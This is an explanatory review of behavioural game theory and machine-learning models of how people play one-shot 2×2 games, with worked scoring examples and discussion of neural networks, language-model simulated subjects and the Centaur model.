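# Predicting how people play two-person games with AI models, and testing the predictions against human data

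## Two-person games, models of human play, and how a prediction is scored

Behavioural game theory studies how people choose when the outcome also depends on someone else's choice. Its basic tool is the two-person game, in which an experimenter shows two people their options and what each combination of options pays, has them choose without seeing each other's choice, and pays them accordingly. Economists and psychologists have collected a large amount of data on such games and developed mathematical models that predict what people do. More recently, researchers have begun to make these predictions with machine learning. Some train neural networks on the data, and others tell a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to take a participant's place.

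*How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) lists three groups who want predictions of human play: cognitive scientists studying how people reason about one another, designers of economic systems tuning the rules, and builders of AI agents that have to coordinate with humans. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, hope for a broader use, in which social scientists could test ideas cheaply before paying for a full experiment. A language model that stands in for a human participant is called a simulated subject. A simulated subject given only the rules of the game, with no persona and no fitting to human data, is called a baseline agent.

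Playing a game well and predicting how people play it are separate abilities. A program that always finds the most profitable choice can still predict people's choices poorly, because many people miss that choice or don't want it. This happens even in a game small enough to work through by hand.

### Reading a payoff matrix

A payoff matrix is the table that gives each player's payoff for every combination of choices. Here is one, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

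| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 8 |
| **Defect** | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

If both players cooperate, each gets 10. If both defect, each gets 5. If only one defects, the defector gets 8 and the cooperator gets 2.

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected choices in 2,416 games of this size for *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. Because such tables take some getting used to, they explained an example cell by cell and gave participants a short quiz on it before letting them begin. Each participant then played 20 different games, with a new anonymous opponent each time and no feedback until the end. Choices that people make the first time they play a game, before any feedback, are called initial play. Most of the models described below are models of initial play, not of learning over repeated rounds,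 which is a different problem.

Researchers label the four payoffs with letters. R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P the punishment for mutual defection. T is the temptation, which goes to a lone defector, and S is the "sucker's payoff", which goes to a lone cooperator. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, had language models play the games of an earlier experiment in Barcelona, which held R at 10 and P at 5 and varied the other two. With those two fixed, T and S decide what sort of game it is:

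| Game | Order of payoffs | Example with R = 10, P = 5 | The player's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | T = 12, S = 2 | Defecting pays more whatever the other does, yet two defectors earn 5 each where two cooperators earn 10 |
| Stag Hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | T = 8, S = 2 | Cooperating pays best if the other cooperates and worst if not |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | T = 12, S = 7 | Each does best by doing the opposite of the other, and mutual defection is the worst result |
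| Harmony | R > T and S > P | T = 8, S = 7 | Cooperating pays more whatever the other does |

The matrix above is therefore a Stag Hunt. Participants need not see the loaded words, and in Barcelona they chose between two colours instead. The four types are only a small part of the possible games. In the classification that Zhu and colleagues use, each player's own payoffs can fall into 12 distinct orders, which makes 144 combinations. In most of these, the two players face different problems.

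### Models of what people choose

The oldest forecast is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. At equilibrium, both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and both cooperate in Harmony. The Stag Hunt has three equilibria. Both players cooperating is one, because switching would lower a player's payoff from 10 to 8. Both defecting is another, because switching would lower it from 5 to 2. In the third, a mixed equilibrium, players randomise. If the other player cooperates with probability $x$, cooperating earns $10x + 2(1-x)$ on average and defecting earns $8x + 5(1-x)$. The two are equal when $5x = 3$, so $x = 0.6$. If both players cooperate 60% of the time, neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

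So equilibrium theory gives three predictions for this game: 0%, 60% and 100% cooperation. Which one counts as "the Nash prediction" depends on a rule the researcher adds. Cera Palatsi and colleagues start with half the population cooperating and let the strategy with the higher payoff spread. Half is below the 60% tipping point, so cooperation dies out and their rule predicts 0%. Manning and Horton's procedure prefers an equilibrium that gives both players higher payoffs than the alternatives, so it would predict 100%. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, avoid the choice by reporting the best-fitting equilibrium, the worst-fitting one and the average over all of them. A claim that a model beat Nash equilibrium therefore depends on which equilibrium the study used.

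People also often make choices that have zero probability in every Nash equilibrium. Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten published datasets covering 142 two-player games, and in 82% of the games at least one participant made such a choice.

The models designed to predict better rely mainly on two ideas. The first is that people reason only a few steps. In a level-k model, level-0 players follow a simple rule without thinking about the opponent, usually choosing at random. Level-1 players best-respond to level-0 players, level-2 players best-respond to level-1 players, and so on. In the Stag Hunt above, a level-1 player expects the opponent to cooperate or defect with equal probability. Cooperating then earns an average of 6 and defecting earns 6.5, so the player defects. A level-2 player expects the opponent to defect and so defects too.

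The forecast depends heavily on the level-0 rule. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) makes the general point that anyone using such a model must first choose a level-0 rule, and that this rule drives what the higher levels do. Suppose level-0 players cooperate because they go for the largest payoff in the table, the 10, instead of choosing at random. Level-1 players then expect cooperation and cooperate too, as does every level above them, so the forecast changes from near-universal defection to universal cooperation.

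In the cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k, each player best-responds to a mixture of all lower levels. In the usual version, from Camerer, Ho and Chong in 2004, the levels follow a Poisson distribution with one parameter, the average number of reasoning steps. They recommended setting it to 1.5. At that value about 22% of players are at level 0, and half of those cooperate by chance. Everyone else defects, so the forecast for the Stag Hunt is 11% cooperation. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that a much lower value, between 0.51 and 0.59, fit their pooled data best. At 0.55 the forecast is 29%.

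The other idea is that people make mistakes, and make fewer of them when mistakes cost more. This is quantal response: noisy choice in which better options are chosen more often, but not always. The standard form is the logit formula. If $u_C$ and $u_D$ are the average payoffs a player expects from cooperating and defecting, then

$$P(\text{cooperate}) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_C}}{e^{\lambda u_C} + e^{\lambda u_D}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda (u_C - u_D)}}$$

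The parameter $\lambda$, which Wright and Leyton-Brown call precision, controls how noisy the player's choices are, and a larger $\lambda$ means less noise. At $\lambda = 0$ the player chooses each option with equal probability. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1.

The two ideas can be combined. A level-1 player with $\lambda = 1$ in the Stag Hunt expects 6 from cooperating and 6.5 from defecting, so they cooperate with probability $1/(1 + e^{0.5})$, about 38%. A level-2 player who expects opponents to cooperate 38% of the time cooperates about 25% of the time. Repeating this step leads to a quantal response equilibrium, where every player responds noisily to everyone else's noisy play. In this game, the equilibrium cooperation rate is about 6%.

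Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the predictions of Nash equilibrium or level-k, but it makes the level-1 player with $\lambda = 1$ cooperate less than 1% of the time. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore converted all their games to expected cents before fitting any models. Of the models they took from the literature, quantal level-k, which combines limited reasoning with noisy response, predicted best overall.

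### How an AI model produces a forecast

All the models above turn a payoff matrix into a probability for each option. Researchers get the same thing out of AI models in six main ways:

- They train a neural network on recorded human choices, so that it takes in the payoffs and returns the share of people who will pick each option.
- They have a language model play the same game many times and count how often it picks each option.
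- They ask a language model outright what share of people would choose an option.
- They stop the text just before the name of an option and read off the probability the language model assigns to each possible next word.
- They write several different instructions, run the model under each, and weight the resulting agents so that the mixture matches some human data.
- They fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on records of human choices, and then take a forecast from it in one of the ways above.

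Zhu and colleagues used the first way, Cera Palatsi and colleagues used the second, and Manning and Horton used the fifth, with instructions that describe how many steps ahead a player thinks.

The second way adds sampling error. Cera Palatsi and colleagues ran each game 20 times per model. If a model's true cooperation rate is 45%, its rate in 20 plays will typically differ from that by about 11 percentage points by chance alone. These errors largely cancel when averaged across a hundred games, but the forecast for any single game is rough. Manning and Horton ran their baseline agent 1,000 times on the 11–20 money request game, where players ask for a sum between 11 and 20.

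### Scoring the forecasts for one game

Suppose 100 people play the Stag Hunt and 45 of them cooperate. The figure is invented, but it makes the arithmetic concrete.

A forecast of how a group will behave needs a score that covers the whole distribution of choices. The hit rate, the share of individual choices a forecast gets right, is the obvious score but a bad one. If 45 of 100 people cooperate, a forecast that everyone defects gets 55 choices right. The correct forecast of 45% cooperation gets only 50.5 right on average, because it divides its predictions between the two options. d'Eon and colleagues show that the hit rate always gives a better score to forecasts that overstate the most popular option.

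Squared error, the simplest score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and observed shares of cooperators. For the mixed equilibrium that is $(0.60 - 0.45)^2 = 0.0225$, and for the level-1 player with quantal response it is about 0.005. d'Eon and colleagues add up the squared differences for every option, which doubles the figure in a game with two options, so comparing numbers across studies requires knowing which convention each study follows.

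KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution predicts another; zero means a perfect match. With observed shares $p_a$ and forecast shares $f_a$ for each option $a$, it is

$$\sum_a p_a \ln \frac{p_a}{f_a}$$

For the mixed equilibrium this is $0.45 \ln(0.45/0.60) + 0.55 \ln(0.55/0.40)$, or about 0.046. For the level-1 player it is about 0.011. The table below gives the scores for these and other forecasts, with squared error computed on the cooperation rate alone.

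| Forecast | Cooperation | Squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| Level-1 with quantal response, $\lambda = 1$ | 38% | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 60% | 0.0225 | 0.046 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, average of 1.5 steps | 11% | 0.115 | 0.364 |
| Everyone defects | 0% | 0.2025 | infinite |
| Everyone cooperates | 100% | 0.3025 | infinite |

The coin-flip forecast scores best. When people split nearly evenly in a single game, a 50% forecast does very well without any theory of how people play. With only 100 participants, a true rate of 50% could also easily have produced the observed 45%. Distinguishing good models from lucky ones requires scoring them over many games, including some where people strongly favor one action.

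The table also shows how much playing well differs from predicting what people do. Against these players, cooperating earns an average of $10 \times 0.45 + 2 \times 0.55 = 5.60$ points and defecting earns $8 \times 0.45 + 5 \times 0.55 = 6.35$, so the best player always defects. A forecast that everyone plays this way is wrong about 45 people in 100, and its KL divergence is infinite because it gives cooperation zero probability.

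The infinities come from the logarithm. If a forecast gives defection a probability of zero and 55% of people defect, the term $0.55 \ln(0.55/0)$ is infinite. The same thing happens with a language model that cooperates in 20 plays out of 20. The score is infinite however close the rest of the forecast is. d'Eon and colleagues give an example with three options, which 1%, 19% and 80% of a sample choose. A forecast of 0%, 20% and 80% is nearly perfect and a forecast of 0%, 100% and 0% is far off, yet both score infinity.

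The usual remedy is smoothing, which mixes a little random choice into every forecast. Manning and Horton replace each forecast probability $f_a$ with $(1-\varepsilon) f_a + \varepsilon / K$, where $K$ is the number of options, and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. In effect, players follow the model 80% of the time and choose at random the other 20%. The forecast "everyone cooperates" becomes 90% cooperation, and its KL divergence falls from infinity to 0.63. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 it would be 1.35, so the size of the penalty depends partly on the researcher's choice of $\varepsilon$. Manning and Horton justify 0.2 by citing earlier experiments in which 20–30% random play fitted people well, and they repeat their analysis with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. They don't smooth the cognitive hierarchy model, since its level-0 players already choose at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown instead estimate the amount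 of randomness from training data. d'Eon and colleagues object to any smoothing because it adds a parameter and no longer tests the original theory.

Log-likelihood, the third common measure, is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to all the participants' choices together. For the 100 players it is −73.4 under the mixed equilibrium and −69.9 under the level-1 model. Neither number means much alone, because even a forecast that matched the observed proportions perfectly would score −68.8, or −137.6 for 200 people in the same proportions. The difference between two forecasts' scores is more useful. Here it is 3.5, so the level-1 model made the observed choices about 32 times (roughly $e^{3.5}$) as probable as the equilibrium did. The difference per person is 0.035, which equals the gap between the two KL divergences. Manning and Horton report this per-person log-likelihood ratio,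 averaged over games.

Researchers have not settled which measure to prefer. Wright and Leyton-Brown scored models by likelihood because it takes account of every option's probability and because the observed distribution itself always scores best. A decade later, they co-wrote d'Eon and colleagues' paper, which recommended squared error for reporting how good a model is. Squared error stays finite, is zero for a perfect match and does not grow with the sample. The recommendation does not rule out likelihood as a training target. The two measures usually agree on forecasts that avoid probabilities near zero, as they do in the table. They differ on confident forecasts, such as those of a baseline agent that gives the same answer nearly every time.

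### Correlation and completeness

Studies often report the correlation, across many games, between forecast and observed rates of cooperation. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two rates rise and fall together, but not whether the forecasts are too high or too low. If people cooperate at rates of 30%, 45% and 60% in three games and a model forecasts 60%, 75% and 90%, the correlation is 1 even though every forecast is 30 percentage points too high.

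Mistral was one of the three language models that Cera Palatsi and colleagues tested. Its cooperation rates over the 121 games correlated with the human ones at 0.70, but it cooperated 72% of the time on average, compared with 48% for people. A forecast of overall cooperation based on Mistral would therefore have been far too high.

A correct average can mislead in the same way. The equilibrium forecast in that study averaged 50% cooperation, close to the human 48%, while the language model Llama averaged 40%. But Llama's game-by-game squared error was 0.031, compared with 0.096 for the equilibrium forecast. The equilibrium forecast predicted too much cooperation in some games and too little in others, so its errors cancelled in the average. Of the measures here, game-by-game squared error is the least likely to mislead because it captures both kinds of mistake.

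It still leaves open whether 0.031 is good. Some error is unavoidable, because people differ and the same payoff matrix will not always draw the same choice. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, illustrate the problem with two forecasts that are each right 55% of the time. For the direction of a stock price that would be a striking success, and for the movement of the Earth it would be a failure. Their answer is completeness, which says how far a model's accuracy lies between random guessing (0%) and the best available predictor (100%):

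$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of random guessing} - \text{error of the model}}{\text{error of random guessing} - \text{error of the best predictor}}$$

In the games Zhu and colleagues studied, random guessing has a squared error of 0.0875, and their neural network, which serves as the best predictor, has 0.0073. A level-1 model with quantal response and some risk aversion has 0.0218. Compared with random guessing, the level-1 model reduces the error by 0.0657 and the neural network reduces it by 0.0802, so the level-1 model is 82% complete.

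Nash equilibrium has a completeness of 24% in the same study, but this figure is not comparable with those of most other models. For most models, Zhu and colleagues average two versions of completeness, one based on squared error and one based on R², a measure of how much of the variation in people's choices a forecast accounts for. For Nash equilibrium they use only the R² version. The squared error of Nash equilibrium is 0.1625, nearly twice that of random guessing, which would give a completeness of about −94%. Their R² evidently behaves like a squared correlation, since otherwise a forecast worse than guessing could not score above zero. So the 24% means that equilibrium's predictions tend to rise and fall with people's choices across games, not that they get a quarter of the way from guessing to the best forecast.

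The top of the scale is also an estimate. Fudenberg and colleagues set it with a lookup table, which records what one group of people chose in each game and uses those choices to predict another group's. The table needs many participants per game. A neural network can replace it when there are fewer, but the network may miss patterns that a better predictor would find. The 100% mark would then be too low, and every model would look more complete than it is. Fudenberg and colleagues also found that the same model can score quite differently on different sets of games.

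Completeness also doesn't show whether a model is accurate only because it is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern. Testing on games left out of the fitting, as Wright and Leyton-Brown do, can show that a model has merely memorised its data, but not whether it would have fitted whatever people did. Economists therefore pair completeness with restrictiveness, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes as a test of how well a model can approximate artificial datasets. A model that fits all of them places no limits on how people might play.

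*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) measures how well theories predict with no fitting to the test data, using only parameter values that earlier research considers plausible. It tests them on how people value simple lotteries, not on games. Expected utility, the textbook theory of choice under risk, keeps 85% of its fitted completeness. Prospect theory, its best-known psychological rival, keeps 66%. A third theory, disappointment aversion, keeps 3%, so nearly all of its apparent success came from the fitting. An AI model tuned to human choices can likewise owe its score to the tuning, and high completeness on the data it was tuned to cannot show whether it does.

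## Tests on a large bank of one-shot 2×2 games

Testing a model on games left out of the fitting works well only with many games, which researchers lacked for years. Wright and Leyton-Brown's 142 games were enough to rank theories but few for training a flexible model. In 2016 they and Jason Hartford nonetheless trained a deep neural network on pooled data of this kind, and it predicted play better than the best hand-built models. In 2019 Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang used machine learning to improve the theories themselves. They looked for games that an algorithm predicted well and the theories predicted badly, and found that the level-1 model improved when they added some risk aversion, a preference for safer payoffs. They also got better forecasts from a decision tree that chose which of two economic models to apply to each game.

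Zhu and colleagues pursued both lines of work with 17 times as many games as Wright and Leyton-Brown had. Their games are one-shot, meaning each person plays each game only once.

### Building the bank

Every game has eight payoffs, four for each player, all whole numbers from 1 to 50. To generate each payoff, Zhu and colleagues drew a ceiling at random between 1 and 50, then drew the payoff at random between 1 and that ceiling. Small payoffs are therefore much more common than large ones, and the average is about 13 points.

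They then threw out every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, a pair of definite choices from which neither player wants to switch. This removes games like the penalty kick, where the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the kicker picks and the kicker wants the opposite. Whatever the two do, one of them would rather have done something else, and in the only equilibrium both randomise. In 18 of the 144 combinations of payoff orders, one player gains by matching the other's choice and the other gains by mismatching. Removing these leaves 126, but Zhu and colleagues count 142 types in their bank, so they must sort some games differently. Because the bank contains no games of pure outguessing, such as hide-and-seek or tax inspection, the scores below don't show how well any model would predict play in them.

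Most of the remaining types include a dominant strategy, an option that pays a player at least as much as the alternative whatever the opponent does. Such games are easy to predict and would have outnumbered the rest. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept three games of each type in which both players have a dominant strategy, eight of each type in which one player does, and 22 of each type in which neither does, for a total of 1,208 games. These figures imply that neither player has a dominant strategy in about a third of the games.

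The bank has 2,416 game instances, counting each game twice because predicting each player's choice is a separate problem. People played each game from both sides, but always saw themselves as the row player. The 4,673 participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each played 20 games, with no feedback between games and a new random opponent every time. This produced 93,460 choices, or about 39 per instance. The software swapped rows and columns at random so that a habit of picking the top row would not be mistaken for strategy.

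Participants earned $2 for a ten-minute session, plus a cent for each point they scored in one randomly chosen game, so a worse choice usually cost them a few cents at most. People might think harder with more money at stake, and this dataset doesn't show how much that would change the results.

Zhu and colleagues trained the models that contain a neural network on 80% of the games, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and scored them on the last 10%. They fitted the other models on 90% of the games and scored them on the remaining 10%. They repeated this ten times with new random splits and averaged the results. Each model was therefore scored on games not used to train it, though those games came from the same random generator and the same pool of players as the rest.

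### From Nash equilibrium to a neural network

Zhu and colleagues show the following game as an example of what participants saw. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other chooses C | Other chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| **Choose B** | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

The other player never does worse with C than with D, and does much better with C if the row player chooses A. Against C, the row player gets 34 from B and 17 from A. The row player chooses B in every Nash equilibrium, so the equilibrium forecast is 100% B.

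Forecasts this extreme do badly across the bank, so Nash equilibrium has nearly twice the squared error of a 50/50 forecast. Its completeness fell from 24% in the 2024 preprint to 22% in the 2025 *Nature Human Behaviour* version.

A level-1 player ignores the opponent's payoffs and treats C and D as equally likely. In the example, A then averages 23.5 points and B averages 24.5. B is ahead by only one point, so a player who responds noisily leans towards it without being sure to choose it. Risk aversion can reverse this. Zhu and colleagues replace each payoff $x$ with

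$$U(x) = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha x}}{\alpha}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means that each extra point adds less value once the payoff is already high. With $\alpha = 0.1$, chosen here for illustration, A is worth 8.84 and B is worth 8.72. The forecast tips towards A, because A's worst outcome is 17 and B's is 15. Across the bank, level-1 with quantal response is 77.5% complete, and adding risk aversion brings it to 82%.

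The simple version of the level-k model with quantal response assumes that players expect their opponents to be as noisy as they are. Zhu and colleagues instead use one precision parameter $\lambda$ for the player's own choices and another for the choices the player expects from the opponent. This raises the level-2 model from 79% to 86%. A level-3 model with the same change reaches 86.5%, and quantal response equilibrium reaches 86%. The three models score almost the same, although they make quite different assumptions about how many steps ahead people think.

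The neural network that sets the 100% mark makes no assumptions about how people reason. It takes the eight payoffs, passes them through three layers of 300 units each, and predicts the share of people who will choose A.

To find out what the network had learned that the theories lacked, Zhu and colleagues built hybrids. Each hybrid keeps the level-k formula but hands some of its parameters to a neural network. In the simplest, the network reads the payoff matrix $G$ and sets only the player's own precision, and the formula does the rest:

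$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(G)\,[EU(A) - EU(B)]}}$$

Here $EU$ is an option's expected value after the adjustment for risk. A level-1 model of this kind is 91% complete. A level-2 model in which networks set both the player's own precision and the precision the player expects of the opponent reaches 96%. Letting a network also choose the mixture of levels in each game raises this to 97%.

Most of the gain comes from letting the player's own noise vary from game to game. The level-2 model reached 94% when only that noise varied, but 74% when only the noise players expect from their opponents varied, which is worse than the 86% it reached with no network. The fitted precision averages 9.28 for players' own choices and 1.09 for the choices they expect from others, so in the model, at least, people act as if their opponents were much more erratic than themselves.

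### The lowest possible error

The network's squared error of 0.0073 includes some error that no forecaster could remove. With about 39 people per game instance, the observed share of A choices differs from the true share by chance. If the true share is $p$ and $n$ people choose, the standard error of the observed share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 0.08 when people split evenly and 0.05 when 90% make the same choice. Even someone who knew the true share would have an average squared error of $p(1-p)/n$.

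The average of $p(1-p)$ over the whole bank follows from the coin flip's score. For any observed share $q$, $q(1-q) = 0.25 - (q - 0.5)^2$, and the average of $(q-0.5)^2$ is exactly the coin flip's squared error, 0.0875. Observed shares understate $p(1-p)$ slightly, and dividing by $n - 1$ instead of $n$ corrects for this. The noise floor is therefore

$$\frac{0.25 - 0.0875}{38.7 - 1} \approx 0.0043$$

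The calculation assumes every instance has the same number of players. The numbers actually vary a little, so the true floor is slightly higher.

Subtracting the noise floor from a model's squared error and taking the square root estimates how far its forecasts typically lie from the true shares. The table below gives this estimate for the main models. It also gives completeness recomputed from squared error alone, with the noise floor instead of the network as the 100% mark.

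| Forecast | Squared error | Completeness, as published | Completeness against the noise floor | Typical miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.0875 | 0% | 0% | 29 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.1625 | 22–24% (R² only) | −90% | 40 |
| Level-1, quantal response, risk aversion | 0.0218 | 82% | 79% | 13 |
| Level-2, same plus separate belief noise | 0.0182 | 86% | 83% | 12 |
| Level-2 hybrid, networks set both kinds of noise | 0.0109 | 96% | 92% | 8 |
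| Hybrid with a mixture of levels | 0.0096 | 97% | 94% | 7 |
| Neural network | 0.0073 | 100% | 96% | 5 |

So the network comes close to the best possible score on this bank, and using it as the benchmark inflates the other models' scores only slightly. Completeness does make the models look closer together than they are. The level-1 model's 82% sounds close to the hybrid's 96%, but its forecasts miss by about 13 points and the hybrid's by about 8.

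### What makes a game hard

The hybrids suggest that people are noisier in some games than in others, but a high score alone is weak evidence for this. Because $\lambda(G)$ can take any positive value, the level-1 hybrid can forecast any share between 50% and 100% for the option with the higher expected value, so it is badly wrong only where most people prefer the other option. The level-2 hybrid has even more freedom, because its second network can change what the player expects the opponent to do, and therefore which option looks better. Testing on held-out games limits this freedom somewhat, since the noise has to follow a pattern that carries over to new payoffs. Evidence of difficulty from something other than the choices would still help.

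Zhu and colleagues looked for such evidence in two steps. They first asked which features of a game go with the noise the network assigned to it. They listed 18 candidate features and ran a LASSO regression, a method that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Seven features survived, and their weighted sum is the complexity index. It is higher when:

- the player's best possible payoff is large compared with the opponent's (weight 0.85)
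- the payoffs vary a lot (0.40)
- finding the equilibrium takes more steps of reasoning (0.38)
- the player's largest payoff is high (0.30)
- the two options are hard to compare (0.28)

It is much lower (−0.80) when some equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoffs. Asymmetry between the players' payoffs lowers it slightly (−0.09).

The measure of how hard the options are to compare, called excess dissimilarity, comes from research on lotteries. It is the average gap between the two options' payoffs across the opponent's choices, minus the gap between their average payoffs. In the example game, the payoff gaps are 17 and 15, which average 16, and the average payoffs differ by 1, so the score is 15. The score is high because each option is far better in one column and far worse in the other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better in both columns, so the score is zero.

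A high maximum payoff was associated with harder games and asymmetry with simpler ones, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues had expected. The index is a readable but rough summary of what the network learned, and it accounts for only a third of the variation in the noise the network assigned.

Zhu and colleagues then checked the index against other signs of difficulty. In the main experiment, people took longer over games with a higher index, with a correlation of 0.21. The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants, who also rated after every choice how sure they were that it was their best decision. In this experiment, the index correlated with response time at 0.23 and with uncertainty at 0.24. As before, the share of people choosing an option rose less steeply with its advantage in expected payoff in the more complex games.

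These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.24 means that the index accounts for about 6% of the variation in uncertainty across games. But the index came only from other people's choices in other games, and it still predicted how long new participants took to choose and how unsure they felt. That would be expected if some games are harder for people, but a coincidence if the networks' noise settings were only a flexible way to fit the data.

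Zhu and colleagues also tested the models on the new games, fitting them to the first experiment and scoring them on the second. Level-1 with quantal response and risk aversion had an error of 0.0203, the level-2 hybrids had errors between 0.0102 and 0.0109, and the hybrid with a mixture of levels had an error of 0.0081. The ranking was the same as in the first experiment. The preprint gives identical error, R² and standard errors for the neural network in both experiments. The second set of figures looks carried over from the first, so the network's score on the new games is best treated as unknown.

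### Asking language models about the same games

All the models so far either encode a theory of play or learned from this dataset. A language model might need neither, because its training text includes a great deal about how people behave. The Princeton senior thesis *Training Large Language Models on Human Strategic Behavior* (2026) tested twelve language models on Zhu and colleagues' games. Each model read a description of a game in ordinary language and estimated what share of people would choose each option. Larger models generally came closer to the human shares, but none predicted them as well as a level-k model with quantal response, which has only a few parameters. The language models fell short even though the human data had been public and might have been in their training data.

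The formula has an advantage because Zhu and colleagues fitted its parameters to this dataset, while the language models had not been fitted to it. The thesis then fine-tuned four instruction-following models on the human choice shares and tested each on the original forecasting task and on a new task in which the model chose a move in the game. Fine-tuning made the forecasts more accurate and moved the models' own choices closer to human play and to Nash equilibrium.

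Before fine-tuning, the models were overconfident and put nearly all their probability on one option. The way they improved on the new task was less encouraging, because fine-tuning made them less confident by about the same amount in every game, whatever the payoffs.

A uniform change like this can improve a model's score. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 99% in two games. In the easy game 90% of people choose A, and in the hard one 55% do. The average squared error is 0.101. If the model lowers its confidence to 75% in both games, the average error falls to 0.031. But the forecast for the easy game gets worse, and the model still makes the same forecast for both games. Lower confidence can also bring a model closer to equilibrium and to human play at the same time, if some of its confident choices were ones that neither people nor the theory favoured.

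Zhu and colleagues' hybrids get most of their advantage from letting the noise vary between games, but these fine-tuned models did not distinguish between games in this way when they chose moves. The thesis concludes that a model can match human behaviour better without any game-specific understanding, and that standard scores may not reveal the difference. One could test this directly by checking whether a model's confidence falls more in games with a high complexity index.

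The training a model receives before fine-tuning may also matter. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared base models with aligned models, which have had further training to make them helpful assistants. The base models were usually better at predicting people's choices in multi-round games.

### Centaur, fine-tuned on 160 experiments

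The largest attempt to fine-tune a language model on human choices covers much more than games. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments rewritten as text, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. They made their model, Centaur, by adding 0.15% more parameters to Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and training only the added ones. The training counted only the text that recorded a participant's choice, so Centaur learned to predict responses and not instructions.

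In the main test, Centaur predicted each choice in a new participant's session from the record of everything that came before it. Binz and colleagues scored the predictions by negative log-likelihood per choice, where lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, unmodified Llama 0.58, and specialised psychological models 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, while the others gave about 56–57%.

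Psych-101 consists mostly of experiments on learning, memory and individual decisions. Binz and colleagues say they still want to add economic games, among other domains, but they tested Centaur on two-person games in two places.

One test re-ran a 2022 study by Jeroen van Baar and colleagues, in which participants watched players in four economic games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, and guessed their moves. Some watched human players and others watched an artificial player with similar overall statistics. Centaur took the participants' place and guessed 64% of the human players' moves correctly and 35% of the artificial ones. The people in the original study had also found the artificial players much harder to predict. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that the gap in Centaur's accuracy means the model has picked up something important about human cognition.

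That is one possible reading. With two options, guessing at random gets 50% right, so 35% means Centaur's guesses about the artificial players were systematically wrong. A model that always expected ordinary human motives would show the same pattern. The 64% is also a different measure from the scores on Zhu and colleagues' games. It is the success rate of a simulated observer who has watched a player's earlier moves, while those scores rate forecasts of how a group will split on a new game.

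The other test used data from Elif Akata and colleagues' study of people playing repeated games with language models. None of this data was in Psych-101. Centaur predicted the human choices better than Llama did, and the statistics Binz and colleagues report imply that the test covered about 3,900 choices. They show the scores only in a chart, and they did not compare Centaur with a level-k or quantal response model in this test. Neither test included the 2,416 one-shot games, and how Centaur would compare with a level-1 player on those is an open question.

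### Objections to Centaur

The most important objection for one-shot games is that much of Centaur's accuracy may come from patterns in a person's earlier choices in the session, not from the task. Someone who has just pressed the same key three times, for example, may be likely to press it again whatever the task. The preprint *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that such patterns account for much of Centaur's advantage. Centaur still beat the specialised models when it was given only the record of past choices, without the task. When it was given the task without the record, it did worse than those models in some experiments.

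Binz and colleagues' own data support the same conclusion. They estimated the best possible score in two experiments, one on choosing between gambles and one on choosing between money now and money later. With the session record available, Centaur beat this estimated limit, which is possible because the limit ignores patterns across a person's successive choices. When Centaur had to predict each choice on its own, it lost its lead, matching the specialised models and getting about halfway to the limit.

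The condition without a record of earlier choices is closest to forecasting how a group will play a game it has never seen, because no one in the group has made any choices yet. If the same result holds for games, Centaur would probably do about as well in such forecasts as a good conventional model, and the advantage in its headline scores would not carry over.

Musslick (2025) finds that when Centaur is used as a simulated subject, the sessions it generates differ from those people produce. Generating a whole session is harder than predicting a person's next choice from that person's real history. Binz and colleagues had tested generated sessions in three of the 160 experiments, one of them the game-watching study. In another, a task of choosing between two slot machines, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. But a model can match people's average score and still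 get the details of their behaviour wrong, and the other 157 experiments were not tested this way.

Other critics doubt that Centaur reveals much about the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model has not been severely tested, that it behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple manipulations or absurd instructions, and that predicting behaviour is not explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that a system like this could fit almost any data with statistical regularities, including data that people did not produce, so its success does not make it a model of cognition. For a researcher who only wants forecasts, the implausible behaviour matters more than the lack of an explanation, because a model that ignores odd instructions could also ignore an unusual payoff matrix, and forecasts are most useful for new games.

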